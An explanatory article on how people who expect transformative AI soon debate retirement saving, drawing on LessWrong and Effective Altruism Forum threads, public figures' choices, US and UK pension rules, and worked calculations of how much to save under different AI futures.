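# How people who expect transformative AI soon discuss retirement saving, debt and spending

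## Why short AI timelines raise a question about retirement saving

Since about 2022, people who expect artificial intelligence to transform or end the world within years have publicly debated whether to keep saving for old age. Most of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. Some posters have stopped saving. Most say they still save, and a few say they save more because of AI. Critics have treated ordinary saving as a sign that those who save doubt their own forecasts.

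Retirement saving became the usual test because it involves a long delay. A 30-year-old who saves a dollar for retirement puts off spending it until about 65. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the dollar grows to about $5.50 over those 35 years. That is a good trade as long as the saver lives to 65, still owns the investment and still needs the money. Somebody who expects AI to overturn the economy in the 2030s can't take those conditions for granted, as most savers can.

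Economists usually explain saving as consumption smoothing, which means spreading spending evenly over a lifetime because an extra dollar is worth less in a rich year than in a poor one. Wages stop at retirement, so workers save for the years after. This makes sense only if they would otherwise be poorer in retirement than they are now. If AI makes everyone rich before then, workers are poorer now than they will be in retirement, and if AI kills everyone, they will have no retirement to save for. In both cases, consumption smoothing implies spending more today.

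Other long-range decisions come up in the threads. When a LessWrong user asked in 2022 *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, the answers covered children, careers, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and a mouth guard for tooth grinding, which one person was inclined to skip because the damage was so far off. But a pension, unlike a child or a career, brings little until retirement. Retirement saving is also easy to ask about. Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, conveys a well-known pessimist's outlook in a headline that any American employee would understand.

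### The accounts

A 401(k) is a US retirement account that an employer sets up. Part of each pay cheque goes into investments, and the saver gets a tax advantage. With a pre-tax account, the saver pays income tax on withdrawals. With a Roth account, the saver pays income tax on the money before it goes in and owes no tax on the growth in retirement. Withdrawing money before age 59 and a half usually costs a 10% penalty on top of any tax due. A person can also open a Roth account without an employer, called a Roth IRA, and can withdraw the original contributions at any time without tax or penalty.

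Many employers match retirement contributions up to a limit, for example by adding 50 cents for each dollar the employee pays in. An employee who contributes nothing gets no match. One reply to *Rational retirement plans*, a 2023 LessWrong post that argues against saving, described missing the match as taking a pay cut.

British posters use the word "pension" for retirement saving. UK law makes employers enrol most of their staff in a workplace pension. Employer and employee together must contribute at least 8% of a band of the employee's earnings, including at least 3 percentage points from the employer. Employees can opt out, but then lose the employer's contribution. Savers normally can't withdraw the money before age 55, rising to 57 in 2028, and the tax charge on early withdrawals can reach 55%. A British saver who expects the world to change in ten years therefore gives up more access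 to their money than an American one.

### Timelines and p(doom)

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Posters also write "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, or "superintelligence", though not always with the same meaning. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive, and "short" usually means within about ten years. People often reduce these probabilities to a single figure. One commenter in the 2022 thread quoted the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano as giving a 40% chance of a "singularity" by 2040, which leaves 60% for later or never. A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

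Forecasts of AI catastrophe can vary widely even among people at the same event. In June 2023, Jolly hosted an event on AI governance in London and asked the guests, around 70 people, to stick a note on a graph of the time until AGI against the probability of catastrophe (Jolly 2024, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*). Most notes clustered around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years, and the second-largest cluster was at roughly 75% in about seven years. A 35-year-old guest would be 55 at the time of the first forecast, with most of a pension already built up, but only 42 at the time of the second.

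Discussions often conflate how soon transformative AI will arrive with how likely it is to kill people. A reader of *AI practical advice for the worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) objected that some of the questions depend on the first and hardly at all on the second. Retirement saving depends on both, and also on how asset owners would fare in an economy with transformative AI.

### Four futures, and what savings are worth in each

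Posters divide the possibilities differently. One reply to *Rational retirement plans* listed eight, half of which involved a sudden leap in AI capability. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) lists fewer. Four possibilities recur across the threads.

Extinction is the simplest case. If AI kills everyone before the saver retires, the savings are worth nothing, and the saver has missed what the money could have bought earlier.

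Another reason people might not need savings is that everyone could share in the abundance AI creates. *Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence would make a dollar buy so much that dollars would stop mattering. It claims that happiness levels off at an income of roughly $200,000 a year, and that this threshold would keep falling until perhaps a dollar a month bought everything a person needs. Several replies disputed the levelling off because, as they understood the research, happiness keeps rising with income, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Another commenter noted that people who had all the comfort they wanted might still want to spend money on others. If so, savings would keep some value, though far less than a pensioner's savings have now. Elon Musk, the best-known believer in this future, predicted that within a decade or two people won't need to save for retirement,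 according to Schrager (2026) in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. Schrager counters that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

In a third future, AI transforms the economy and wealth still matters. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes how this could happen. If AI does nearly all the work people are now paid for, and does it better, faster or more cheaply, human labour loses its market value and people live on what they own or what the state gives them. Many posters expect the state to provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Denkenberger accepts that it may not come, or may not be enough, and adds that savings would probably grow fast in such an economy while the cost of living fell. A young doctor in India, answering the 2022 question, doubted that India could ever afford such a payment and was saving to emigrate to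 a country that could. A reply to *Rational retirement plans* described a hypothetical company that uses AI to cure ageing, charges patients a share of their net assets, and orders its waiting list partly by wealth. Savings could be worth more to someone on that list than in any normal retirement.

A future in which wealth still matters may be unlikely, and modest savings such as a 401(k) might not help even then. One self-described optimist in the 2022 thread, who put the odds of an acceptable outcome at about 94%, kept an index fund only as a hedge, to be tolerably well off in a future they considered less likely. They said the fund would matter only if humans aligned AI with their interests, there was little or no basic income, shares kept paying returns, and money remained useful, and they called that combination unlikely. Another commenter thought capital markets could be as much at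 risk as wages. The Indian doctor suspected that if a small group controlled a superintelligence, only people close to being billionaires could bargain for better treatment.

The last possibility is an ordinary future, in which AI does not overturn the economy before a person retires and savings work as they do now. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that this might happen if developers run out of training data and of ways to improve their systems, or if regulation and other barriers keep AI out of much of the economy. In 2025 a reader replied that this now seemed less likely than world leaders agreeing on something sensible. In this future, anyone who has saved nothing will be poor in old age.

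Put together, these give a rough formula. Extinction contributes nothing and shared abundance next to nothing, so

worth of a saved dollar ≈ P(transformed economy) × its worth there + P(ordinary future) × its worth there.

Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, reports meeting people who avoid retirement accounts because they think things will go either so well that they won't need the money or so badly that they'll be dead. Savings count only in the remaining futures, so p(doom) alone doesn't determine how much someone should save. A person who puts 70% on extinction and 10% on shared abundance has the same reason to save as a person who puts 10% on extinction and 70% on abundance, if both divide the remaining 20% among other futures in the same way. The disagreement about saving is mostly about how likely those other futures are and how bad it would be to reach them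 with nothing saved.

### The RAND precedent

Mowshowitz writes that this question is not new. He says the RAND Corporation's nuclear planners "famously did not contribute to their retirement accounts" because they thought they would die before they could use the money. A reader looked for a source for this claim and couldn't find one.

A passage in Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) gives a first-hand account of forgoing a retirement plan, but only by him and one colleague. Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, years before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. He recalls that he and Alain Enthoven were the youngest members of their department. "Neither of us joined the extremely generous retirement plan RAND offered," he writes. They were in their late twenties, and neither thought he had a chance of collecting on it. The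 Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are you really in a race?* quotes the passage from page 38.

Ellsberg's account covers only two people. His mention of their age suggests that older colleagues did join, though he doesn't say so. Andrew Rice's 2017 profile of Ellsberg in *New York Magazine*, which the history site Bunk excerpts, tells the story about Ellsberg alone and takes it from his own writing, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

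Mowshowitz thought the strategists' outlook was perhaps not so crazy, given how many close calls the Cold War produced, but he still advises his readers to save. *Are you really in a race?* treats that outlook as one of several symptoms of a group believing it was saving the world, and its author had heard people in AI-risk circles make the same remarks about pensions.

Ellsberg is an awkward example to follow because the "missile gap" he and his colleagues feared didn't exist. US intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps sooner, and thousands later in the decade. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92. But nuclear war was a real danger even without the gap, and John F. Kennedy later put the odds of it during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.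 Ellsberg's long life doesn't prove that his forecast was unreasonable when he made it, since he could only have written a memoir if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

### The threads, and what kind of record they make

LessWrong users were discussing long-term saving well before the recent surge in AI, for example in a thread that Zerner (2015), in *Saving for the long term*, began. The main contributions since 2022 are these:

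- 2022: *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong question with answers from cutting 401(k) contributions to taking out loans.
- 2023: Mowshowitz answers practical questions from worried readers, including whether to save.
- 2023: *Rational retirement plans* argues on LessWrong for planning only 20 years ahead; most replies disagree.
- February 2024: Jolly recounts, on the Effective Altruism Forum, conversations about AI between 2017 and 2023, and commenters report what they do about their own pensions.
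- 19 February 2024: Kaufman defends retirement accounts for people with short timelines.
- 3 February 2025: CyrilB (2025), in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, puts the question to the Effective Altruism Forum and gets three short replies.
- 2 March 2025: Denkenberger proposes scaling retirement saving to the probability that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement.
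- 18 November 2026: Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asks LessWrong users who have stopped to explain why.

These posts come from people who chose to write them, so they are very weak evidence of how many people have stopped saving. Someone who saves as before has little reason to post about it, and someone who has emptied an account may not want to. Neither of the first two people to answer Annapurna reported having stopped. One doubted that the reasoning made sense, without mentioning their own savings, and the other was trying to be more careful with money than before.

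Individual answers are hard to interpret as well. One person in the 2022 thread used to save at an extreme rate in order to retire early and now spends more. That could be because of short timelines, or because they took a break from work during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them. Another worries less about retirement savings but is in their twenties, when plenty of people with no views on AI save little. The story behind Jolly's title, about an organisation where everybody takes the minimum pension, is something a researcher said at a party in 2022, and Jolly warns that it comes from a so-so memory. Press interviews are also biased, since journalists have little reason to report that an AI researcher pays into a 401(k) every month.

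A survey could settle some of this if it collected people's timelines, ages and incomes, and what they paid into retirement accounts before and after they came to expect transformative AI. Nobody in these threads cites such a survey. The closest they come to a count is Jolly's wall chart, which covered only what the guests expected to happen.

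## The case for saving less, or for keeping money within reach

### Who has stopped or cut back

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, is probably the best-known person to have stopped saving for retirement because of AI. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said on a podcast in October 2026, as Gioino reports. He had told The Atlantic much the same in August 2025. He still has a 401(k) from a job at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. When the host asked whether he saw a better than even chance that humans won't be around in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point." That explains why he doesn't start saving again, but not why he stopped years before ChatGPT, and Gioino doesn't report what odds he gave then.

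Dan Hendrycks, director of another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason in 2023, when he was in his late twenties. He thought the risk of catastrophe was substantial over a long horizon, and he wanted to be ready for something like a war fought with AI, so he wasn't paying into his 401(k). "I would want that to be more liquid," he said of his money in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, a report by the American business radio programme Marketplace. This is a reason to keep savings outside a retirement account, but hardly a reason to save less, since someone who expects a disaster they might survive could well want more savings than usual.

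Sharon Korinek, who used to work in corporate finance, told Marketplace about an extra, very expensive holiday that year. She and her husband Anton, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, weren't saving for college because they didn't expect their children, then 8 and 6, to go. She didn't mention stopping retirement saving. Everyone the reporter spoke to who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

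One user of the Effective Altruism Forum had opted out of workplace pension schemes. After their timelines shortened sharply in 2020, they also put off having a second child and, for their career, spent two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their family lived in Boston. Another user's timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months, which they compared to a terminal diagnosis. They were still saving for retirement, but were spending more freely and throwing more parties.

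In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a researcher tells Jolly that his colleagues took only the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need one. The title overstates his claim. If he meant the legal minimum for enrolled staff, they were still building up a pension. Jolly wondered for weeks afterwards whether to pay less into his own, but doesn't say that he did.

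Most commenters who mentioned their own pensions were paying in. "Datapoint: I put money in my pension," wrote one. Another suggested that people who work on preventing global catastrophes could think of their pension as a performance bonus. The exception was a commenter who regretted any money they had put into their "super", the Australian term for a pension. The week before that comment, Google had announced its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI had announced its video generator Sora. The commenter explained that the late end of their AGI forecast had moved earlier, and had shifted more than their median date. The late end matters most for a pension, because a young saver needs one if AI arrives after they retire, or never.

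### If money will soon be useless

*Rational retirement plans* advises people in their 20s to 40s to plan only 20 years ahead, because superintelligence will probably arrive within that time and make money useless, through either extinction or abundance. The post says long-term savings will return "almost nothing", but that doesn't follow if the outcome is only probable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI makes money useless before a 30-year-old reaches 65. At a 5% real return, a dollar saved at 30 would grow to about $5.50 by 65, so even a 20% chance of being able to spend it gives an expected $1.10. That isn't close to zero, though whether it is worth giving up a dollar today depends on how much the saver would enjoy the money at each age.

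Several replies made this objection without the arithmetic. One said that short timelines might justify saving less for retirement, but probably not saving nothing, since reaching old age with no money would be very unpleasant, especially for someone used to spending all their income. Denkenberger's rule scales saving to the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement. Someone who would normally save $6,000 a year and puts that chance at 30% would save $1,800.

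Another reply pointed out that people can spend long-term savings early, so investing for ten years is nearly the same as investing for 40. Someone answered that shares have lost value over some ten-year periods but never over 20, which matters to a cautious investor. Still, commenters mentioned several uses for savings within the post's 20-year period, such as leaving a job to work for a few years on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), taking time to think after losing a job to automation, and moving without caring how much the house sells for. These are reasons to save, though not necessarily in a pension.

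One commenter doubted the forecast because earlier generations had expected the Second Coming, nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology and had been wrong each time. That record is weaker evidence against predictions of extinction than against predictions of utopia, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction.

The same commenter also appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some world. They wrote that even if AI kills everyone in 99% of worlds, you will experience only the other 1%, and in many of those you'll want something to live on. But a dollar spent today benefits its owner in every world, whereas a dollar saved for old age does so in at most 1% of them. The argument favours saving only if spending today has no value.

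### Stopping now and starting again later

In the comments on *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a more careful case for stopping retirement saving. Another commenter, born in 1964, had advised hedging, having grown up among people who saw little point in long-term plans because of the bomb. Gwern replied that nobody had ever mentioned a RAND strategist ending up destitute for lack of a pension, and argued that people like that can earn good money into old age and can also change their minds. Gwern expected the next five to ten years to show whether AI was becoming much more frightening or had stalled, and a person who had stopped saving could start again then. If AI turned out to be powerful but safe, that person would be investing at the start of what might be the greatest boom in history.

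The cost of a pause depends on its length. The table shows how much a person must save each year to have $500,000 in today's money at 65, assuming a real return of 5%.

| Age at which saving starts | Payment each year | Compared with starting at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $5,500 | 1.0 times |
| 35 | $7,500 | 1.4 times |
| 40 | $10,500 | 1.9 times |
| 45 | $15,100 | 2.7 times |

Someone who waits until 40 has about $55,000 more to spend in their thirties, then has to save about $4,900 more each year for 25 years. A well-paid programmer could manage that, but many people couldn't. The table also leaves out employer matching, which an employee can't claim later for the years they missed.

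A boom would make catching up easier. If real returns rose to 9.4% when the late starter turned 40, saving $5,500 a year would reach $500,000. But someone who had been saving the same amount since 30 would then have about $1.16 million, because the higher returns would also apply to what they had already saved. The late starter would meet the original target but still be much poorer than people who never stopped saving, and would be at a disadvantage if wealthier people bid up the price of housing or care.

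There may also be no boom. If AI stalls, late starters have to make the higher payments in the table without help from the stock market, and they are also most likely to need a pension in that case. The possibility of a boom, which Gwern raises, is therefore less reassuring than the point that people can start saving again.

That point assumes that people who stop saving will start again. Soares has gone about ten years without paying into retirement savings, and what he has seen since hasn't persuaded him to resume. AI hasn't stalled since Gwern wrote in 2024, so a person who stopped saving then on Gwern's reasoning hasn't yet had the signal to start again, and could reach 40 or 45 still waiting for it.

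In another scenario, a commenter suggested to Gwern that someone without savings might die just before a treatment for ageing became cheap. A company would develop the treatment, but American regulators would delay it, and for ten years people could get it only abroad, for a few million dollars. Gwern thought this needed too many coincidences, because the treatment would have to arrive shortly before the person died, at a price they could have paid only with the money they hadn't saved. The commenter replied that medical research is slow enough for the dangerous period to last ten to 30 years. That makes the timing less of a coincidence, but the money in a 401(k) would still have to cover the shortfall.

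### How hard it is to get money out early

Kaufman wrote his post for people who save but avoid retirement accounts so that their money stays available. He thought this was often a mistake in the US, and compared a Roth 401(k) with an ordinary investment account. The owner of a Roth 401(k) can get at the contributions by moving the account into a Roth IRA, though they may have to leave their employer first. The owner of an ordinary account pays capital gains tax even on growth that only keeps up with inflation. Retirement accounts are also better protected in bankruptcy and generally don't count in means tests. Kaufman made an exception for money a person expects to need soon, for example to buy a house.

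Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, telling the user who had opted out of pension schemes that a Roth account should be "strictly better" than a taxable one even if the world were certain to end by 2030. That is true only of the contributions, which can be withdrawn from a Roth IRA at any time without tax or penalty, because growth withdrawn early is usually taxed and penalized.

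Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI and catastrophic risk, objected to Kaufman's post for this reason and called it "catastrophically wrong". Kaufman had written that after five years savers have ways to withdraw gains tax-free before age 59 and a half. Shulman was right that this is mostly untrue. The usual exceptions in US law remove the 10% penalty but leave the income tax on the gains. One exception, "substantially equal periodic payments", also spreads withdrawals over the owner's life expectancy. If the owner's life expectancy is 40 years and AI transforms the world in ten, most of the money will still be in the account.

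Kaufman answered with an example meant to be unfavourable to Roth accounts. A saver under 59 and a half starts with $100,000 of salary, taxed at 24%. The investments double, then grow by another 30% over five years, and the saver wants $152,000 to spend. Capital gains tax is 15%.

- **Pre-tax 401(k).** The whole $100,000 goes in and doubles. The saver converts the account to a Roth IRA and pays $48,000 in income tax, which leaves $152,000. That grows to $198,000. Five years after the conversion the saver can take out the $152,000 with no further tax or penalty, and $46,000 stays in the account.
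- **Roth 401(k).** After income tax $76,000 goes in, and it grows to $198,000. The saver takes out the $76,000 of contributions free. To get another $76,000 in hand they must withdraw $115,000 of gains and lose 34% of it to tax and penalty. About $6,500 is left.
- **Ordinary account.** The saver invests $76,000 after tax, and it also grows to $198,000. Kaufman has them sell $179,000 of investments, pay 15% of that in tax, and keep $19,000 invested.

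The last calculation mistakenly applies capital gains tax to the whole sale instead of only the gain. The gain here is about 62% of the value, so the saver needs to sell only $167,000 and has about $30,000 left. Kaufman called the difference between the Roth and the ordinary account relatively small, but the correction doubles it from about $12,000 to about $24,000.

His figure for the pre-tax account is a little too high. A saver of that age who pays the $48,000 tax from the account normally owes a 10% penalty on that amount, or nearly $5,000. Shulman noted that the saver could pay the tax with other money and convert the full $200,000.

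Shulman also thought the example's tax rates and growth were too low for a person who expects AI soon and invests accordingly. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had risen twentyfold in five years, and he expected AI investments to rise more than tenfold again on the way to a singularity. An account that grew that much would consist almost entirely of gains. At the top federal rates, a Roth owner who withdrew gains early would keep 53 cents of each dollar after 37% income tax and the 10% penalty. In an ordinary account, where the gains would be taxed at 23.8%, they would keep 76 cents, or 44% more.

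The next table applies those rates to $10,000 of salary that grows tenfold, and shows what the saver has after all taxes.

| Account | Withdrawn before 59½ | Withdrawn after 59½ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax 401(k) | $53,000 | $63,000 |
| Roth 401(k) | $36,400 | $63,000 |
| Ordinary account | $49,500 | $49,500 |

The Roth leaves the saver about $13,100 worse off than the ordinary account if they need the money early, and about $13,500 better off if they can wait. On these numbers, it is the better choice only for someone with at least about an even chance of leaving the money alone until age 59 and a half. Many people with short timelines would put their chance lower.

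The pre-tax account does better than the ordinary one in both columns, even with the penalty. At these tax rates, it does better whenever the investments grow more than about threefold, because the saver also earns returns on money that would otherwise have gone to tax at the start. Shulman's objection therefore applies to Roth accounts, not to retirement accounts in general. He was 41 and preferred to make new contributions to pre-tax accounts, and he treated his existing Roth money as insurance in case AI progress collapsed.

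Another commenter asked why this would matter after an AI boom, when the owner could live on a tiny fraction of the account and leave the rest invested. Someone replied that the owner might want to spend the money altruistically, on things such as labour or computing power. A high tax on withdrawals is tolerable for someone who takes out only a little to live comfortably, but not for a donor who wants to use the whole account before a deadline.

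### Kokotajlo's three years

Daniel Kokotajlo was in that position. He worked at OpenAI at the time and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In reply to Kaufman's exception for money needed soon, he wrote that he expected to need his within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. If AGI did come that soon, he planned to donate large parts of the money to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and to work on making AGI go better. A retirement account doesn't suit that plan, and Kaufman's exception seems to cover it. An ordinary account also helps donors because Americans can generally give shares that have gained value directly to a charity without paying capital gains tax.

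Off the top of his head, Kokotajlo put 15% on AGI arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% on 2027, 5% on each of 2028 and 2029, 3% on 2030 and 2% on each year from 2031 to 2035. That comes to 45% by the end of 2026 and 78% by the end of 2035, leaving 22% for later or never. One commenter thought he should put more probability on the years after 2026. They argued that if a $5 billion training run gave mediocre results, companies might wait years before risking money on a larger one.

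Kokotajlo is now more confident that transformative AI will arrive soon than he was then. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If he had only removed 2024 to 2026 from his earlier forecast and scaled up the probabilities of the remaining years, he would give 2027 an 18% chance, and his median would be about 2033. The comparison is rough because "AGI" and fully automated AI research aren't the same milestone.

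His forecast for a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", has also moved earlier. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median had moved to November 2027.

The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each give a forecast that assumes companies go as fast as is technically possible. Their median dates for an Automated Coder are close together, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. But the dates by which they are 90% sure of one are decades apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. A person who is 30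 today turns 65 in 2061. On Lifland's forecast, there is more than a one in ten chance that AI won't have replaced even programmers by then, which gives that person a much stronger reason to keep paying into a pension than Kokotajlo's forecast does.

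## The case for continuing to save, or saving more

### Planning for the futures in which savings count

Mowshowitz thinks AGI is very likely to wipe out everything of value if it arrives reasonably soon. He still advises his readers to save for retirement "to most (but not all) of the extent" that they otherwise would. He prefers to call this building up assets, because money might help someone influence events long before they retire.

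Some of his reasons concern life today. He argues that people who aren't ready for a normal old age will worry about it, and will find it hard to admit a mistake about AI if that means facing ruin. He expects living as if there were no tomorrow to be fun for a day or a month and then to feel empty. Savers get peace of mind now, so they benefit even if AI kills everyone in 2035. But peace of mind may not require a full pension, since a year's expenses in the bank might be enough for some people. People who never worry about old age don't get this benefit from saving.

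Kaufman gave a different reason in a post after his defence of retirement accounts. He thought AI could bring serious changes within two to five years, and he planned for that at work, where he helps build a system to detect new pathogens. At home he saved for retirement, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead and raised his children for a world roughly like that of the recent past. He reasoned that his savings won't have made much difference if everyone ends up rich or dead, and that his private choices matter most if AI changes the world no more than the internet did. He may save differently now, since the EA Forum's *Personal finance* page lists his May 2026 post *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*.

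Card players call this kind of reasoning "playing to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if the ace is coming, because otherwise nothing they do matters. A forum commenter called hold_my_fish applied the idea to extinction. In the example, Alice and Bob agree that there is a 50% chance the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. Counting the money only if she survives, Alice loses $250,000 on average, because she dies with or without it if the Earth explodes and is $500,000 worse off if it doesn't. Counting the $1 million in both cases makes the sale look like an average gain of $250,000, since she has only a 50% chance of having to give up the house.

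Only the first calculation includes what Alice can do with the money today. Leaving that out makes sense in a card game, where the only prize comes at the end, but Alice could enjoy a very good party tonight even if it was her last. So playing to your outs is good advice only if spending today is worth little. hold_my_fish doubted that a party could be worth half a million dollars to someone with an even chance of needing the money.

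A commenter replying to Annapurna in November 2026 made a milder version of the argument, writing that a person who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them. That is true, but it leaves open how much they should give up now for that plan.

### How much Alice should spend

The LessWrong user lexande answered hold_my_fish with a calculation. Suppose Alice has $5 million in savings and future income to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year if she spreads it evenly. Her utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of her spending does her the same amount of good. Money earns no interest, and there is a 50% chance that the world ends in five years.

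Call her yearly spending *c* for the first five years and *d* for the 45 years after that, and call the chance that the world ends *p*. Alice wants to make

5 log *c* + (1 − *p*) × 45 log *d*

as large as possible, while 5*c* + 45*d* comes to $5 million. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar of spending does good in proportion to 1/*c* now and 1/*d* later. But Alice can spend the later dollar only if the world survives, so on average it is worth (1 − *p*)/*d*. If either dollar is worth more than the other, she should move money towards it. At the best plan the two are equal, which gives

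*d* = (1 − *p*) × *c*.

When *p* is 50%, Alice should therefore spend $182,000 a year for five years and half that, $91,000 a year, afterwards. On lexande's scale, this raises her expected utility from 82.5 with steady spending to 82.9. A raise of about 3%, from $100,000 a year to $103,000, would do her as much good.

The table shows results from the same method for other probabilities. The last column gives the raise, on top of a steady $100,000 a year, that would benefit Alice as much as switching to the best plan.

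| Chance that the world ends in five years | Best yearly spending now | Best yearly spending later | Equivalent raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $122,000 | $98,000 | 0.25% |
| 50% | $182,000 | $91,000 | 3% |
| 70% | $270,000 | $81,000 | 12% |
| 90% | $526,000 | $53,000 | 77% |

lexande concluded that anyone who gives a significant probability to a future without an AI boom should save almost as much as if they had never heard of AI. The numbers don't quite support that. Suppose Alice earns $150,000 a year. On the steady plan she saves $50,000 of it, and on the best plan at 50% she saves nothing and draws $32,000 a year from her existing savings. Her best plan changes a good deal, but she loses little by ignoring it unless she is very confident that the world will end.

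Alice can lose much more by overreacting. lexande also tried a plan in which she spends $550,000 a year for five years and $50,000 a year after that. With a 50% chance of the world ending, this plan is as bad for her as a 23% cut in steady spending.

The result depends on Alice paying no interest. To spend $182,000 a year, she has to bring forward about $409,000 from later years. If she borrowed it at about 1.3% a year above inflation and repaid it over the following 45 years, the interest would cancel the whole benefit. She could still gain a little by borrowing less. lexande thought she probably wouldn't bother if she had to pay interest.

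If the world still has a 50% chance of ending, but in 20 years instead of five, the best plan is worth as much to Alice as a raise of about 6%, because she has longer to enjoy the extra spending. The November thread gives an 80% chance of death in two years. With those figures, she should spend $431,000 a year for two years and $86,000 a year for the remaining 48. The two years of lavish spending cost her surprisingly little later on, and the plan is worth as much to her as a 14% raise.

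Gwern objected that hold_my_fish had considered only destruction and normality, and that the possibility of very fast growth gives people another reason to spend now. lexande replied that the calculation is the same whether money stops mattering for happy or unhappy reasons, so *p* has to include both. Someone who puts 20% on extinction and 50% on abundance within five years belongs in the 70% row of the table, where the best plan is worth a 12% raise. Neither addressed a future in which the economy booms and people still need their own money.

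### Denkenberger's rule

Denkenberger's rule, which scales saving to the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement, is much simpler than lexande's calculation. He had started on a more complicated model but thought people were more likely to use a simple rule.

Logarithmic utility gives a similar answer. Suppose a worker would normally save $12,000 of an $80,000 salary, and their savings have a 60% chance of being useful in retirement. The rule gives $7,200, while logarithmic utility gives about $7,700. The second amount is higher because the formula sets retirement spending in proportion to current spending, which rises when the worker saves less. Denkenberger also found that people might want to save somewhat more than his rule suggests, though he aimed to keep the risk of running out of money the same. He thought the difference mattered little for young people, who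 can adjust as they learn more.

The rule's larger weakness is that it treats savings as worthless in every future with transformative AI. Denkenberger doesn't believe that himself, given his doubts about basic income. He says people who expect AI to take their jobs soon should save more, though he suspects the ability to change direction quickly would help them even more than money. He also makes an exception for people whose employers match contributions generously.

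Many people who save less think of spending the money on a bucket list. Denkenberger says that if AI goes well, most of the things on such a list will become cheaper and easier, and he recommends giving much of the money to good causes while it can still make a difference. The other person who replied to Annapurna also saw no reason to hurry through a bucket list unless superintelligence would take away the chance to do something on it. Extinction would take away every such chance, so the case for travelling now is much stronger for someone with a high p(doom) than either of them allows.

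In *financial-life*, a commenter pointed Denkenberger to a fuller model, a web app by Becker. Users set inputs such as their initial cash, the number of years and the number of paths to simulate, and the app plots how their finances could develop. Denkenberger said it takes AGI into account and called it "way better than my heuristic". A model like this can show how often someone runs out of money, which a single multiplication can't, but the user still has to decide how likely each future is.

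### Saving against the loss of a job

Most of the arguments so far favor saving as much as usual or somewhat less. The case for saving more begins with the possibility that someone loses their income to AI and goes on living.

Consider a worker with $200,000 in savings who expects to earn another $800,000. If AI ends their career tomorrow, they have only a fifth as much to live on, so with logarithmic utility an extra dollar is worth five times as much to them. Suppose they put 60% on extinction or abundance, 20% on losing their career in this way and 20% on an ordinary future. Compared with a world without AI, the average worth of a saved dollar is

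0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2.

This worker should save more than usual, even though they think their savings will probably be useless. But they should save less than usual if they expect enough state support. If they would receive benefits worth $300,000 after losing their career, an extra dollar of savings would be worth only twice as much to them then as in an ordinary future, and its average value across all the possible futures would fall to 0.6 times its ordinary value. So people who agree about the chance of extinction can reasonably save very different amounts if they disagree about basic income.

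Fast investment growth matters less than it seems to. If a person has only their savings to live on and those savings grow tenfold, each dollar they saved buys ten times as much. But the person is also ten times richer, so with logarithmic utility each extra purchase is worth a tenth as much to them, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the usual advice to keep six months' expenses for emergencies suits the economy of the last hundred years, but that people could be out of work for much longer if AI automated office work widely. Another replied that in many such scenarios share prices would soar, making shareholders far richer. That would help people who already have large investments, but a young worker with $10,000 in shares would need them to rise a great deal to replace a salary.

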